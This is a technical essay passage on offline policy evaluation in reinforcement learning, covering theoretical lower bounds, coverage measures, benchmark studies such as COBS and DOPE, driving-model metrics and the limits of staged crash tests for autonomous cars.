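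Ordinary situations pay nothing until the last decision, when they pay 1 or −1 with an average of r₀. The special situations pay fixed amounts proportional to r₀, chosen so that the value function is linear. Linearity makes the value of the last special situation 10 × 0.316, or 3.16, times that of an ordinary one. One decision earlier, taking the first action in an ordinary situation leads to that special situation, so this action is already worth 3.16 r₀, and the special situation there is worth 3.16 times as much again. Over ten decisions the factor reaches 100,000. In general,

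$$V(\pi) = r_0\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H/2}$$

The candidate's value is 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is 0.00001. The logged data differ between these two cases only in the last reward, which is 1 with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.500005 in the second. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 1/r₀² observations of the last reward, which is (d/2)^H, or ten billion.

Fitted Q-evaluation gives the right answer on average here, but an error in the last fit also grows by a factor of 3.16 with every step back. With a million records for each decision, its typical error would be about 141, even though the true value is either 0 or 1. Running the candidate policy once would reveal its exact value, because its rewards are not random.

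The problem is otherwise small and regular. It has 110 situations and two actions, and the value function of every policy, not just the candidate's, is linear in the features. The log covers the features perfectly but contains none of the situations that the candidate would visit, so the density ratio is infinite. Only the assumed linear relation links the logged situations to the ones the candidate would visit. More records do help here, though very slowly, unlike in the hard shoulder example, where no such link existed.

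With discounted rewards, even this can fail. In a version of the lane example with a discount factor of 1/2, lane 1 gives no reward and lane 2 gives an unknown reward R at each step. A car in lane 2 then has a value of R + R/2 + R/4 + ... = 2R, and a car in lane 1 has a value of R. The value is R times the lane number, so realizability holds for every R. A log that contains only decisions made in lane 1 covers the single feature but contains no information about R, however long it is.

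One can fairly object to the ten-billion-record construction that a log of complete drives would contain the special situations, because drivers who took the first action would end up in them. Wang, Foster and Kakade therefore give another construction in which a single policy collects all the data. Its log contains the special situation, but never with the action the candidate would take there. The number of records needed still grows exponentially with the horizon, although in this version only the candidate's value function has to be linear.

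### When the log covers too much

These constructions leave out something that the candidate would do, so one could still hope that bounded density ratios, together with realizability, would be enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, prove that they are not. (This is Dylan Foster; Dean Foster co-wrote the paper of 2020.)

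In a simplified form of their problem, the candidate's first action leads at random to one of a huge number of middle situations. It can reach only some of them. From a reachable one, the next step leads either to an ending X, which pays 1, or to an ending Y, which pays nothing. From an unreachable one, it leads to Y or to a third ending, Z. The log contains reachable and unreachable middle situations in equal measure, situation for situation, and shows which ending followed. It also contains the rewards at X and Y, but not at Z. Two worlds are possible:

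| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle situations that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable situation | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable situation | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z (never logged) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of logged middle situations followed by X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share followed by Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of the candidate | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The candidate policy is twice as good in World 2 as in World 1, yet the endings occur equally often in both logs. The value function also doesn't help separate the reachable situations from the others, because the reward at Z gives all middle situations in a world the same value.

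The log's records of the first action identify some of the reachable situations, but to use them, the evaluator would have to find the same situations again among the records of what happened next. When the middle situations vastly outnumber the records, the evaluator almost never finds a match. Foster and colleagues show that the required number of records grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations. By their calculation, a log of a million records is too small once there are about 10²² situations, which is a modest number if each situation is a different camera image.

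No density ratio in this problem exceeds 16. Foster and colleagues call the cause of the difficulty *over-coverage*: the log includes situations that no policy could reach, and these obscure the relevant ones. Without those records, simple counting would give the answer. In a second construction, every situation is reachable, but the log overrepresents the rarely visited ones. The number of records needed for evaluation then grows either with the number of situations or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

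Both results concern logs of separate steps. A log of complete drives would solve the problem in the table, since the evaluator could follow each drive from its first action to its end. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete drives would help in general. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* that, for evaluation, complete drives do not help in general. Their examples have two actions and a log of complete drives from a single behaviour policy. The largest visit ratio grows only as a power of the horizon, but the number of records needed grows exponentially with the horizon.

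They explain that an evaluator who rarely sees a situation twice, and whose value functions do not distinguish between certain situations, can do no better than treat those situations as one. The log then has to cover what the candidate would do if they really were one situation. In the example from Foster and colleagues, merging all the middle situations makes the candidate appear to reach Z three times in eight, although it never does, and the log has no rewards from Z.

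Learning a good policy can be easier. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove that complete drives are enough if the log covers every policy and every policy's value function is linear. This does not contradict the result on evaluation, which assumes linearity or its equivalent only for the candidate. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of drives they need is of the order of

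$$\frac{C^4 H^7 d^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε the permitted shortfall. With C = 2, ten decisions, 20 features and a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10, this comes to about 26 trillion. So a guarantee that avoids exponential growth can still be useless in practice, at least until someone improves the exponents.

### What makes evaluation possible again

Low shift is one remedy. Let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the log, and Λ̄ the same average one step later, with the candidate choosing the action. Wang, Foster and Kakade require that

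$$\bar\Lambda \preceq C\,\Lambda$$

which means that in every direction of feature space, the average square one step later is at most C times what it is in the log. Their bound on the squared error of fitted evaluation contains the product of these factors over all decisions. Over ten decisions, a factor of 1.1 multiplies the bound by 2.6 and a factor of 2 by about 1,000. In the ten-billion-record problem, the factor is about 10.

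For policies that run indefinitely with discounted rewards, Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee if C is below 1/γ². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, C must be below about 1.02, so the log would have to match the candidate to within about 2% in every direction. Such a log is of little use for judging a policy that departs substantially from past practice. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a log that narrowly fails it may still be good enough.

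Evaluation can tolerate much larger shifts under completeness, which means that the family of functions can represent every target of the fitting step. Fitting then adds no systematic error, and feature coverage is enough to keep the number of records needed reasonable. Completeness helps less with learning a policy than with evaluating one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that realizability, completeness and a log that covers the best policy do not suffice for finding a good policy. A learner may narrow the value function down to a few possibilities and still not know which policy is safe to use.

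Van der Laan and Kallus propose changing only the weights in each fit. They multiply each record's squared error by an estimate of the visit ratio, so situations common under the candidate count for more. In the lane example, this would make an evenly split log behave like the one with 99% of its records in lane 2. If the ratios are exact and the weights are suitably chosen, each round multiplies the error by at most √γ, where γ is the discount factor, even without completeness.

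In practice, the evaluator has only estimates of the ratios. The proof also covers only convex families of functions, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size. Van der Laan and Kallus observe that unweighted fitted evaluation remains widely used because it is simple and works with any standard learning program.

### Measuring coverage through the features

Until recently, each of these settings had its own measure of coverage. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) offers one that applies to all linear value functions and assumes only realizability. The paper analyses LSTDQ, a standard method that solves for all the weights at once instead of working backwards.

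Their measure, *feature-dynamics coverage*, starts with a matrix B, the best linear rule for predicting the next features under the candidate from the present ones. Let φ₀ be the average features at the candidate's first decision, and Σ the average of φφᵀ over the log. Applying B repeatedly gives a predicted average of the features over the candidate's whole run:

$$\mu_\phi = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}B^{t}\phi_0, \qquad C_\phi = \mu_\phi^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu_\phi$$

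C_φ is large if the predicted average points in a direction in which the log has little data. The error of the estimated value is then of the order of

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

apart from terms that fade faster as the log grows, where V_max is the largest possible value and δ the accepted probability of failure. (The sum has to converge for this reading of C_φ, but an equivalent formula applies when it does not.)

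In the lane example with the evenly split log, B is 1.2, the same as the growth of the error. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a start in lane 1, the predicted average lane number is 5, although the road has only two lanes and the true average is 1.8. C_φ is 10. If each lane has its own weight, C_φ is only 1.36 for the same log, candidate and road. The evaluator who uses the lane number therefore needs about seven times as many records for the same guarantee.

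The figure of 1.36 is also the average squared visit ratio because, as Amortila and colleagues prove, their measure reduces to that average when every situation has its own weight. When the features group situations together, the measure becomes a version of the one that Jia and colleagues use. Under completeness, the rule B predicts the next features exactly, and C_φ becomes the standard measure for linear value functions, which uses the features the candidate would actually encounter. The analysis also covers the known results for low shift.

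C_φ is useful to an evaluator partly because it can be estimated from the log, provided that the candidate's starting situations are known. Amortila and colleagues prove an error bound that uses this estimate directly, though the bound has an extra dependence on the number of features. A high C_φ is a good reason to distrust an estimate of the candidate's value, but a low one is reassuring only if the features can represent the candidate's value function, which the log cannot establish for situations it does not contain.

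### More data, worse estimates

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested how much of this matters in practice on six standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making simulated robots hop, walk and run. In each task, they trained a policy by trial and error and used the result as the candidate policy. Their features came from the last hidden layer of the value network from the same training, so realizability should have held at least approximately.

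Every log contained a million samples from the candidate itself, which is far better than an evaluator could normally hope for. They then added samples from a policy that acted at random. For two of the robots, LSTD, a close relative of the method that Amortila and colleagues analyse, gave these typical errors:

| Random samples added | Error, hopping robot | Error, walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
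| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The true values averaged about 321 for the hopping robot and 337 for the walking one. Relative to these values, tripling the log raised the error from under 1% to about 5% in one case and from 4% to 20% in the other. Fitted evaluation generally got worse in the same way, as did tests that used random features instead of the trained ones.

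Wang and colleagues also added a million samples from one of four weaker policies and tested whether fitted evaluation could tell the candidate from the weaker policy. In 19 of the 24 comparisons across the six tasks, the typical error was larger than the difference between the two policies, and in nine the error exceeded 1,000. Four of the five successes came from the running robot task, where the differences between policies were very large.

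The methods caused the failure. The logs still contained all the original samples, and an evaluator who knew which ones came from the candidate could have averaged their rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked well, because at least 30% of the data came from the candidate. The experiments therefore show that irrelevant data can make standard fitting methods inaccurate, but not that ordinary control tasks contain anything like the ten-billion-record problem, in which no method can succeed.

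The lower bounds rely on carefully arranged cases that a real problem would seldom match. In the construction with 20 features, the special situation must combine ten others so that their errors are all in the same direction at each of ten decisions. In the one with over-coverage, two kinds of situation must have exactly the same value. Wang and colleagues also say that offline methods have had successes in realistic settings. The lower bounds show that broad data and good features are not always enough, but they do not predict the error in a given application.

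The experiments are better evidence about typical cases, but they are now more than five years old and concern small simulated tasks. Larger networks trained on more varied data might produce features that come closer to completeness, but not automatically. Training a network to predict one policy's value does not necessarily preserve the information needed to predict the targets of later fits, and a richer family of functions has more targets to represent. Wang and colleagues suggest training features to represent these targets, as a separate aim from predicting value.

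The way Wang and colleagues chose a setting also made their results better than someone with only the log could expect. Fitted evaluation and LSTD both have a setting that limits the size of the weights, and the paper reported results for the one with the smallest true error, which Wang and colleagues could identify only by running the candidate policy. Someone with only the log would have to guess. That person would notice an error of more than 1,000 in the pole-balancing task, where values average about 90, but might miss an error of 20%.

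## How offline estimates compare with real performance

The only direct way to check an offline estimate is to run the candidate policy afterwards. Researchers can do this easily in simulators, and companies can do it on their own websites, so most of the evidence comes from these two settings. Very little comes from hospitals or full-sized cars.

### Error, rank correlation and regret

A check needs several candidate policies, each with an estimated value and a true one. *Error* is the average gap between the two. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the estimates with the true order: it is 1 if they agree, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. *Regret* is the value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best policy. Here is an invented example with four policies and two estimators:

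| | True value | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Policy 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Policy 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Policy 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Average error | | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regret | | 0 | 0.10 |

X has five times the error of Y, but it identifies the best of the four policies and Y doesn't. X is therefore the better choice for a company that only wants the best policy. Y is the better choice for a regulator that approves any policy worth at least 0.75, because X would lead the regulator to reject all four.

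### COBS and DOPE

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) tested 33 estimators on a benchmark of eight simulated environments, usually called COBS. The environments range from a small graph with as few as two decisions to the Atari racing game Enduro, with 1,000 decisions. They found each candidate policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, and they repeated every offline estimate with ten random seeds.

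No estimator consistently performed best. Among the methods that Voloshin and colleagues recommend, the most reliable was a hybrid that switches between a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation, but it came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions.

One study measured the distance between two policies as the largest ratio of their action probabilities, raised to the power of the horizon. Very different problems can be equally distant on this measure. For example, a ratio of 2 over 16 decisions and a ratio of 16 over four decisions both give 65,536. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, the study increased the distance either by lengthening the horizon or by raising the ratio. The longer horizon made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, and a comparable increase in the ratio made them about 100 times less accurate. The usual view at the time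 was that the horizon mattered most.

On Enduro, none of the fitted methods was clearly more accurate than the crude guess that the candidate policy's return would equal the behaviour policy's average return.

COBS did not include logs in which some of the candidate's actions were missing altogether. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) pointed this out and introduced DOPE, a benchmark whose two halves differ in coverage. In the first half, the logs come from programs that learned by trial and error, and they include both successes and failures. The candidates were trained offline on those logs, so their behavior tends to stay close to the logged behavior. In the second half, the logs come from a wider range of sources, such as random movement or a few human demonstrations, and the candidates learned separately by trial and error.

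Rank correlation was 0.69 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. Many tasks in the second half have eleven candidates, and a random ordering of eleven would reach 0.25 more than a fifth of the time. An average of 0.25 over many tasks is better than chance, but estimates with that correlation are a weak guide to ranking the candidates on any one task.

Which method did best depended on the measure. In the second half, fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest error and regret, while reweighting and doubly robust estimates ranked the policies better. On some tasks, a learned model of the world gave every policy much the same value, and on others fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated poor policies. When a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, no method had low error, and only reweighting consistently ranked policies better than random.

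DOPE alone cannot show how much of the fall from 0.69 to 0.25 is due to poor coverage, because the tasks and the way the candidates were trained also changed.

### Who tunes the estimator?

Fitted Q-evaluation has its own settings, such as network size, learning rate and training length, and an evaluator has no held-out labels for tuning them, as a developer would with a classifier. Voloshin and colleagues had already noted this lack of a validation signal. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a chicken-and-egg problem: if training programs are tuned with offline evaluation methods, "who tunes their hyperparameters?"

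Researchers with a simulator can measure a policy's true value and sometimes use it to tune their estimators. Fu and colleagues did this for one estimator on a pole-balancing task, then kept those settings for the other tasks. A hospital could not tune an estimator this way because it would not have the true values. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that evaluators' settings typically must be calibrated with information from outside the log, and that existing methods offer no principled way to tell whether the log is sufficient. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work on the related practice of tuning "offline" methods with unreported live runs.

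Without labels, an evaluator can choose between value functions by testing their consistency, but this can favour a wrong function over the right one. A correct function's value for the current situation should equal, on average, the next reward plus its value for the next situation. The evaluator computes the difference between the two for each logged decision, squares it, and picks the function with the smallest average.

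Suppose a car starts to overtake. Half the time the next lane turns out to be clear and the encounter ends safely, for a reward of 1. The other half, the lane is occupied and the car crashes, for a reward of 0. The evaluator has to choose between two value functions:

| | Value at the start | Value if clear | Value if occupied | Squared mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
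| Wrong function | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The last column adds up the average squared mismatch at the two steps. The correct function's value changes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, and squaring treats that change as an error even though it is due to chance. The wrong function's value varies less, so it scores better. An evaluator could avoid this by averaging several outcomes from the same situation before squaring, but a log of camera images rarely contains the same situation twice.

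Liu and colleagues avoid squaring. For the correct function, lucky and unlucky mismatches cancel out on average in every situation, and they still cancel if one multiplies each mismatch by any number that depends only on the situation and the action. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, uses the competing value functions to supply these numbers. The score of function Q_i is

$$\max_k\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} Q_k(s_t,a_t)\Bigl(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,Q_i(s'_t,\pi)\Bigr)\right|$$

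where s′ is the next situation, Q_i(s′,π) is the function's average value there under the candidate, and the lowest score wins. In the overtaking example, the correct function scores 0 with enough data. The wrong one scores 0.075 if we again add up the two steps, so the tournament picks the correct function.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the correct value function is among the candidates and that a certain matrix computed from the log is safely invertible. They interpret the second assumption as a coverage condition. Tuning is therefore partly a coverage problem, since no score computed from the log can distinguish two value functions if the log doesn't contain the situations where they disagree.

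More recent results on DOPE are sobering. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, returned to four of its simulated robots, with five logs for each and eleven candidate policies, which makes 220 cases. In each case they fitted 60 value functions with different settings and let several selection methods choose one, using 3,200 held-out records. They divided the errors by the range of true values among the policies for that robot:

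| Selection method | Average error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| LSTD-Tournament, original form | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 0.597 |
| Their new method, with importance weights | 0.598 |
| Their new method, without weights | 0.599 |
| Squared mismatch | 0.733 |

All five methods had an average error above 0.5. Guessing the midpoint between the best and worst true values for every policy would give an error of at most 0.5, although that requires knowing the range, which the log does not reveal. The selection methods may not be the only cause of the large errors, because it could also be that few of the 60 functions were good.

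Offline estimates can sometimes separate good policies from bad ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies for bus holding, in which a controller decides how long a bus should wait at a stop. The average value assigned by each policy's own value function was enough to separate the policies that performed well when run from those that performed badly. The values were too low, whereas such estimates are usually too high. Separating two distinct groups is much easier than ranking policies of similar quality, but it may be enough for someone who wants to avoid a disastrous policy.

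### Driving: a different kind of offline score

Most offline tests of driving models measure *imitation error*, the gap between what the model would do and what the recorded driver did, rather than estimating value. These tests are easy to run because they need no rewards or importance weights, but imitation error is only a proxy for how well the model drives. A model that swerves where the driver braked gets the same error whether the swerve would have been safe or fatal. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* gives the example of merging left or right, which can score equally even if one of the lanes has a car in it.

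A low average error can also hide rare, serious mistakes. A driving model that makes a serious steering error for one second in every five minutes is wrong in only 0.3% of frames, but it may crash within a few five-minute drives.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in the CARLA driving simulator. They measured each model's imitation error at several stages of training and then let it drive to a series of destinations. Of two models with similar error, one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most of its trips.

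When the test data were recordings of expert driving from one forward-facing camera, as is usual, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was 0.39 (ignoring the sign) among the better half of the models in an unfamiliar town. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments where noise had pushed the car off course and the expert had to recover. It reached 0.77 when the data also included side cameras, which show roughly what a car pointing the wrong way would see. The models and the error measure stayed the same, but the test data came to include situations that a flawed model gets itself into. This is good evidence that coverage matters, even for a proxy.

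Two other measures, applied to the same narrow data, also raised the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.65. One counts how often the model and the expert disagree about going left, right or straight on, and the other counts steering errors that are large relative to the expert's steering. Codevilla and colleagues then simulated a developer's choices, such as how much training data to use or how deep to make the network. Choosing by squared error gave the best-driving option in 6 cases out of 12, and choosing by the relative measure did so in 10.

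Measures of real driving do not correlate perfectly with each other, so offline estimates should not be expected to correlate perfectly with them. The distance driven between infractions had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of trips completed, but only 0.44 with the average progress toward the destination.

The improved measures held up less well in a harder test. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* used 82 models and 36 simulated routes with an average length of 1.5 km. It compared offline measures with a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions:

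| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Left, right or straight on | 0.22 |
| Relative steering error | 0.56 |
| Error weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |
| The same, with an ensemble of models | 0.80 |

The first two rows are the measures that had reached about 0.65 in 2018. The routes, the models and the definition of success had all changed since then, and the models now controlled speed as well as steering, so it is hard to say what caused the decline. Still, a measure chosen because it predicted driving performance in one set of tests may not predict it in the next.

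The uncertainty-weighted measure is computed by running the model several times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off. Errors count for more where the outputs vary widely. The idea is that models tend to fail when they are unsure, and that these moments are too rare to affect an ordinary average. A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The measure also combines several errors with weights that need tuning, and tuning them to predict driving performance requires driving results from some models.

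The same team repeated the comparison with small remote-controlled vehicles, and neither study tested a full-sized car. In short tests with traffic lights and toys crossing the vehicle's path, the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving. On a longer route through a pedestrian plaza, it was best at predicting whether the car would finish, but plain imitation error was better at predicting the driving score.

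Low correlations in these studies are evidence that imitation error predicts driving performance poorly. Neither study tested reweighting or fitted Q-evaluation as a predictor, so the results don't count against those methods.

### Live tests on websites

A website can compare an old policy with a new one by assigning visitors to them at random and counting the clicks. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls such live tests, known as A/B tests, the gold standard for comparing decision systems. It also uses ideas from offline evaluation to make the live test more precise when the two policies are similar.

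*Breaking Determinism* (2025) checked its offline estimates for advertising auctions on a simulated benchmark and in a two-week live test on a large commercial platform. It reports 92% directional accuracy for click-through rates, meaning the predicted and actual rates moved in the same direction 92% of the time. Auctions do not choose winners at random, which makes offline estimation harder, so the paper uses a probabilistic model that earlier researchers had developed for setting bids.

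Directional accuracy can make an estimator look better than it is. If nine in ten changes raised the click-through rate, an estimator that always predicted a rise would score 90%. Directional accuracy also doesn't measure how close the predicted gain was to the actual gain, which matters when a new policy costs money to run.

Live tests are noisy as well. Suppose that 4% of visitors click and a company shows each of two policies to a million people. The standard error of the difference in click rates is about 0.028 percentage points, and a relative improvement of 1% would be only 0.04 points, so the test could easily make a correct offline estimate of that improvement look wrong.

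*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* tests six estimators on records from two large randomised marketing trials, selected to resemble the log of a company that chose whom to contact. The estimators predicted the average outcome if the company contacted only its most promising customers, and their typical errors were all between 2% and 3% of that outcome. The errors rose by roughly half or more when the "true" answer came from different customers in the same trials instead of the ones the estimators had used. Most of the apparent error came from noise in the trials themselves.

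Errors of 2% or 3% of the average outcome may also be large compared with the differences between policies, because most customers would behave the same way whatever the company did. In a data set of twins from the same benchmark, a reweighting error of 1.6% of the average outcome was 62% of the spread between the policies.

### Separating coverage from other causes

Offline evaluation works best when a policy makes one decision at a time, the system records the probability of each choice, and the reward is exactly what the company cares about. The simulated robots and cars differ in most of these respects. Because these differences occur together, comparing fields cannot show how much coverage affects accuracy, and we need experiments that change coverage and little else.

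Missing data can make an offline estimate wrong even when the horizon is short. In the Yahoo test by Khan, Saveski and Ugander, removing records was enough to make a fitted model overestimate click rates, though the site, the rewards and the horizon of one stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues did something similar with a simulated hopping robot. They mixed records from the candidate policy with records from a policy that hardly covered it, and most selection methods got worse as the candidate's share fell. Van der Laan and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare selection methods in 60 standard cases and 60 with poor coverage. The average errors, in units of reward, were these:

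| Selection method | Standard cases | Poor coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Their new method, without weights | 1.78 | 5.26 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original form | 2.46 | 6.50 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 |
| Squared mismatch | 6.75 | 12.02 |

Poor coverage roughly tripled the error of the best method. The choice of method mattered about as much, since squared mismatch did worse with standard coverage than the new method did with poor coverage.

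They also built new logs for the DOPE robots in which, on average, one run in eleven came from the candidate. With these logs, importance weights improved their method at every sample size they tried. On the original DOPE logs, the weights had made almost no difference (0.598 against 0.599). This suggests that a better method may help little until the log contains some of what the candidate would do.

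The marketing benchmark gives the clearest evidence of how differences between policies affect estimates when no actions are missing from coverage. The behaviour policy always had at least a 2% chance of choosing each action, but the benchmark varied how closely it resembled the candidate. When the behaviour policy used the candidate's own scores, reweighted estimates were off by more than 10% in about 3% of cases. This rose to about 12% of cases when it used unrelated scores, and to 32% when it also followed those scores most strictly.

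In the benchmark's next test, the true probabilities were withheld and had to be estimated from the log. On the same logs, the share of cases in which reweighting failed rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model used to estimate the probabilities. These probabilities were unusually hard to learn, so the failure rates are probably worse than usual, and doubly robust estimates were hardly affected. Even so, part of the advantage that websites have over hospitals may come from record-keeping, because a website can save the probability of each choice, which a doctor can't do.

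Across different logs, a low effective sample size was a fairly good warning of large errors, as long as the probabilities were known. It was much less useful for deciding which candidate's estimate to trust within a single log, which is all that most evaluators have. Candidates with lower effective sample sizes tended to have larger errors in 58% of the 450 logs, compared with about half expected by chance.

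## Why staged crashes do not supply the missing data

If the log contains nothing like what a candidate policy would do, testers could try to create the missing records. For a car, they might put a stopped vehicle or a pedestrian dummy on a closed track, let the candidate drive at it a hundred times and count the collisions. Such a *staged experiment* can include manoeuvres that no logged driver tried, and hitting a soft dummy injures nobody. But it is hard to estimate the candidate's value from the staged collision rate.

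### What a staged test measures

Suppose that crashes are the only outcome of interest. A policy π then crashes at the rate

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_s \lambda^{\pi}(s)\,p^{\pi}(s)$$

where λ^π(s) is the number of encounters of type s per mile when the policy is driving, and p^π(s) is the share of those encounters that end in a crash. A staged test estimates a share like p for the types of encounter that the tester chose. The argument that it cannot replace road data has five premises:

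1. The value of a policy depends on how often each situation arises. On a track the tester decides how often it arises, so the test contains no information about λ.
2. Staging changes the situation. The pedestrian is a dummy, the other drivers know the plan, and speeds stay low enough to protect everyone involved.
3. The policy may react differently to a dummy, because it recognises people and vehicles by how they look and move.
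4. A script puts the car on a collision course. On the road, the car's own earlier decisions affect whether it gets there.
5. People can stage only the situations they have thought of, so some terms never enter the sum.

### A hundred staged encounters

Suppose a car hits the obstacle in 5 of 100 staged encounters. If it would meet one such obstacle per million miles in traffic, this implies 5 crashes per 100 million miles. If it would meet ten, it implies 50. Real obstacles may also be harder to recognise than the staged one. If the car hits 15% of them, the figures triple:

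| Real encounters per million miles | Crashes per 100 million miles if 5% fail | If 15% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 50 | 150 |

The highest rate in the table is 30 times the lowest, and the staged result is the same for all four. Staging more crashes would not narrow this range. With 5 failures in 100, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate on the track is 1.6% to 11.3%, and with 500 failures in 10,000 it is 4.6% to 5.4%. Both intervals apply only to the track, so a road failure rate of 15% is compatible with either.

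The frequency, λ, is often easier to estimate than p. An ordinary log records how often drivers come upon stopped cars, whatever they do next, so we can estimate λ from the log and p from the track. This works as long as the frequency does not depend much on who is driving. A policy that follows other cars closely will meet more sudden obstacles than one that keeps its distance, and we cannot tell how many more from the old log or the track.

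### Dummies, rehearsals and scripts

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund, has tested how much a dummy's appearance matters. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night-time tests of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 car models. Each car approached at 25 mph while an adult-sized dummy crossed its path. With low beams and the federally recommended road lighting, the cars reduced their speed by these amounts on average:

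| Car | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda did better with white clothing than with black, while the Mazda did worse with white. Neither slowed at all for the reflective strips, which resemble those road workers wear. A tester who used only one outfit could therefore badly misjudge how these two cars respond to pedestrians, and could not tell in advance whether the result was too favourable or too harsh.

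The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night-time tests, which used a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, but it hit the dummy in 84% of the new runs. Besides changing the clothing, the new study used mostly low beams, whereas the earlier tests, described in IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, used both low and high beams.

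According to IIHS, pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes on real roads by 27% overall but have a negligible effect in the dark. These figures are averages over many models, so they are not a direct check on the three cars in the table. They do show that one car's perfect record of stopping for a dummy is a poor guide to how much the technology as a whole reduces crashes in traffic.

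The people in a staged scene also behave differently, because they know what is coming. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo prepares its track sessions. The participants rehearse with only one of them moving at a time, mark the points where they must brake and the lines they must not cross, and practise getting out of the way. Waymo then records sensor data while they carry out the manoeuvre safely. Its engineers can later make the encounter more urgent by changing the positions or speeds of the other vehicles in the recording, so the most dangerous part may be simulated.

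Scripted tests can make a careful policy look worse. In one group of Waymo's tests, a new software version braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian than the old one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions. Kusano and colleagues still judged its behaviour more conservative and left it unchanged because it met the pass mark against a reference driver. On a real street, the pedestrian might have seen the car brake and stopped or hurried.

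AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a May 2026 crash, based on a recall filing. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The car would have passed a staged test of obeying hand signals unless someone had thought to block its view after it stopped.

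### Waymo's collision tests

Waymo uses staged encounters to test how its car responds when another road user makes a surprising move, and does not claim that they measure a crash rate. It compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, with response times based on data from real drivers. For each encounter, Waymo runs the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best of the three results. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a new model, developed with TU Delft, for the same purpose.

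Before it started driverless service in San Francisco and more of Phoenix, Waymo ran its software through more than 13,000 scenarios in simulation, mostly with sensor data from a test track. Of the scenarios, 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest involved another vehicle. Waymo divided them into 35 groups and required the software to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver in each group. Kusano and colleagues report that it met these criteria.

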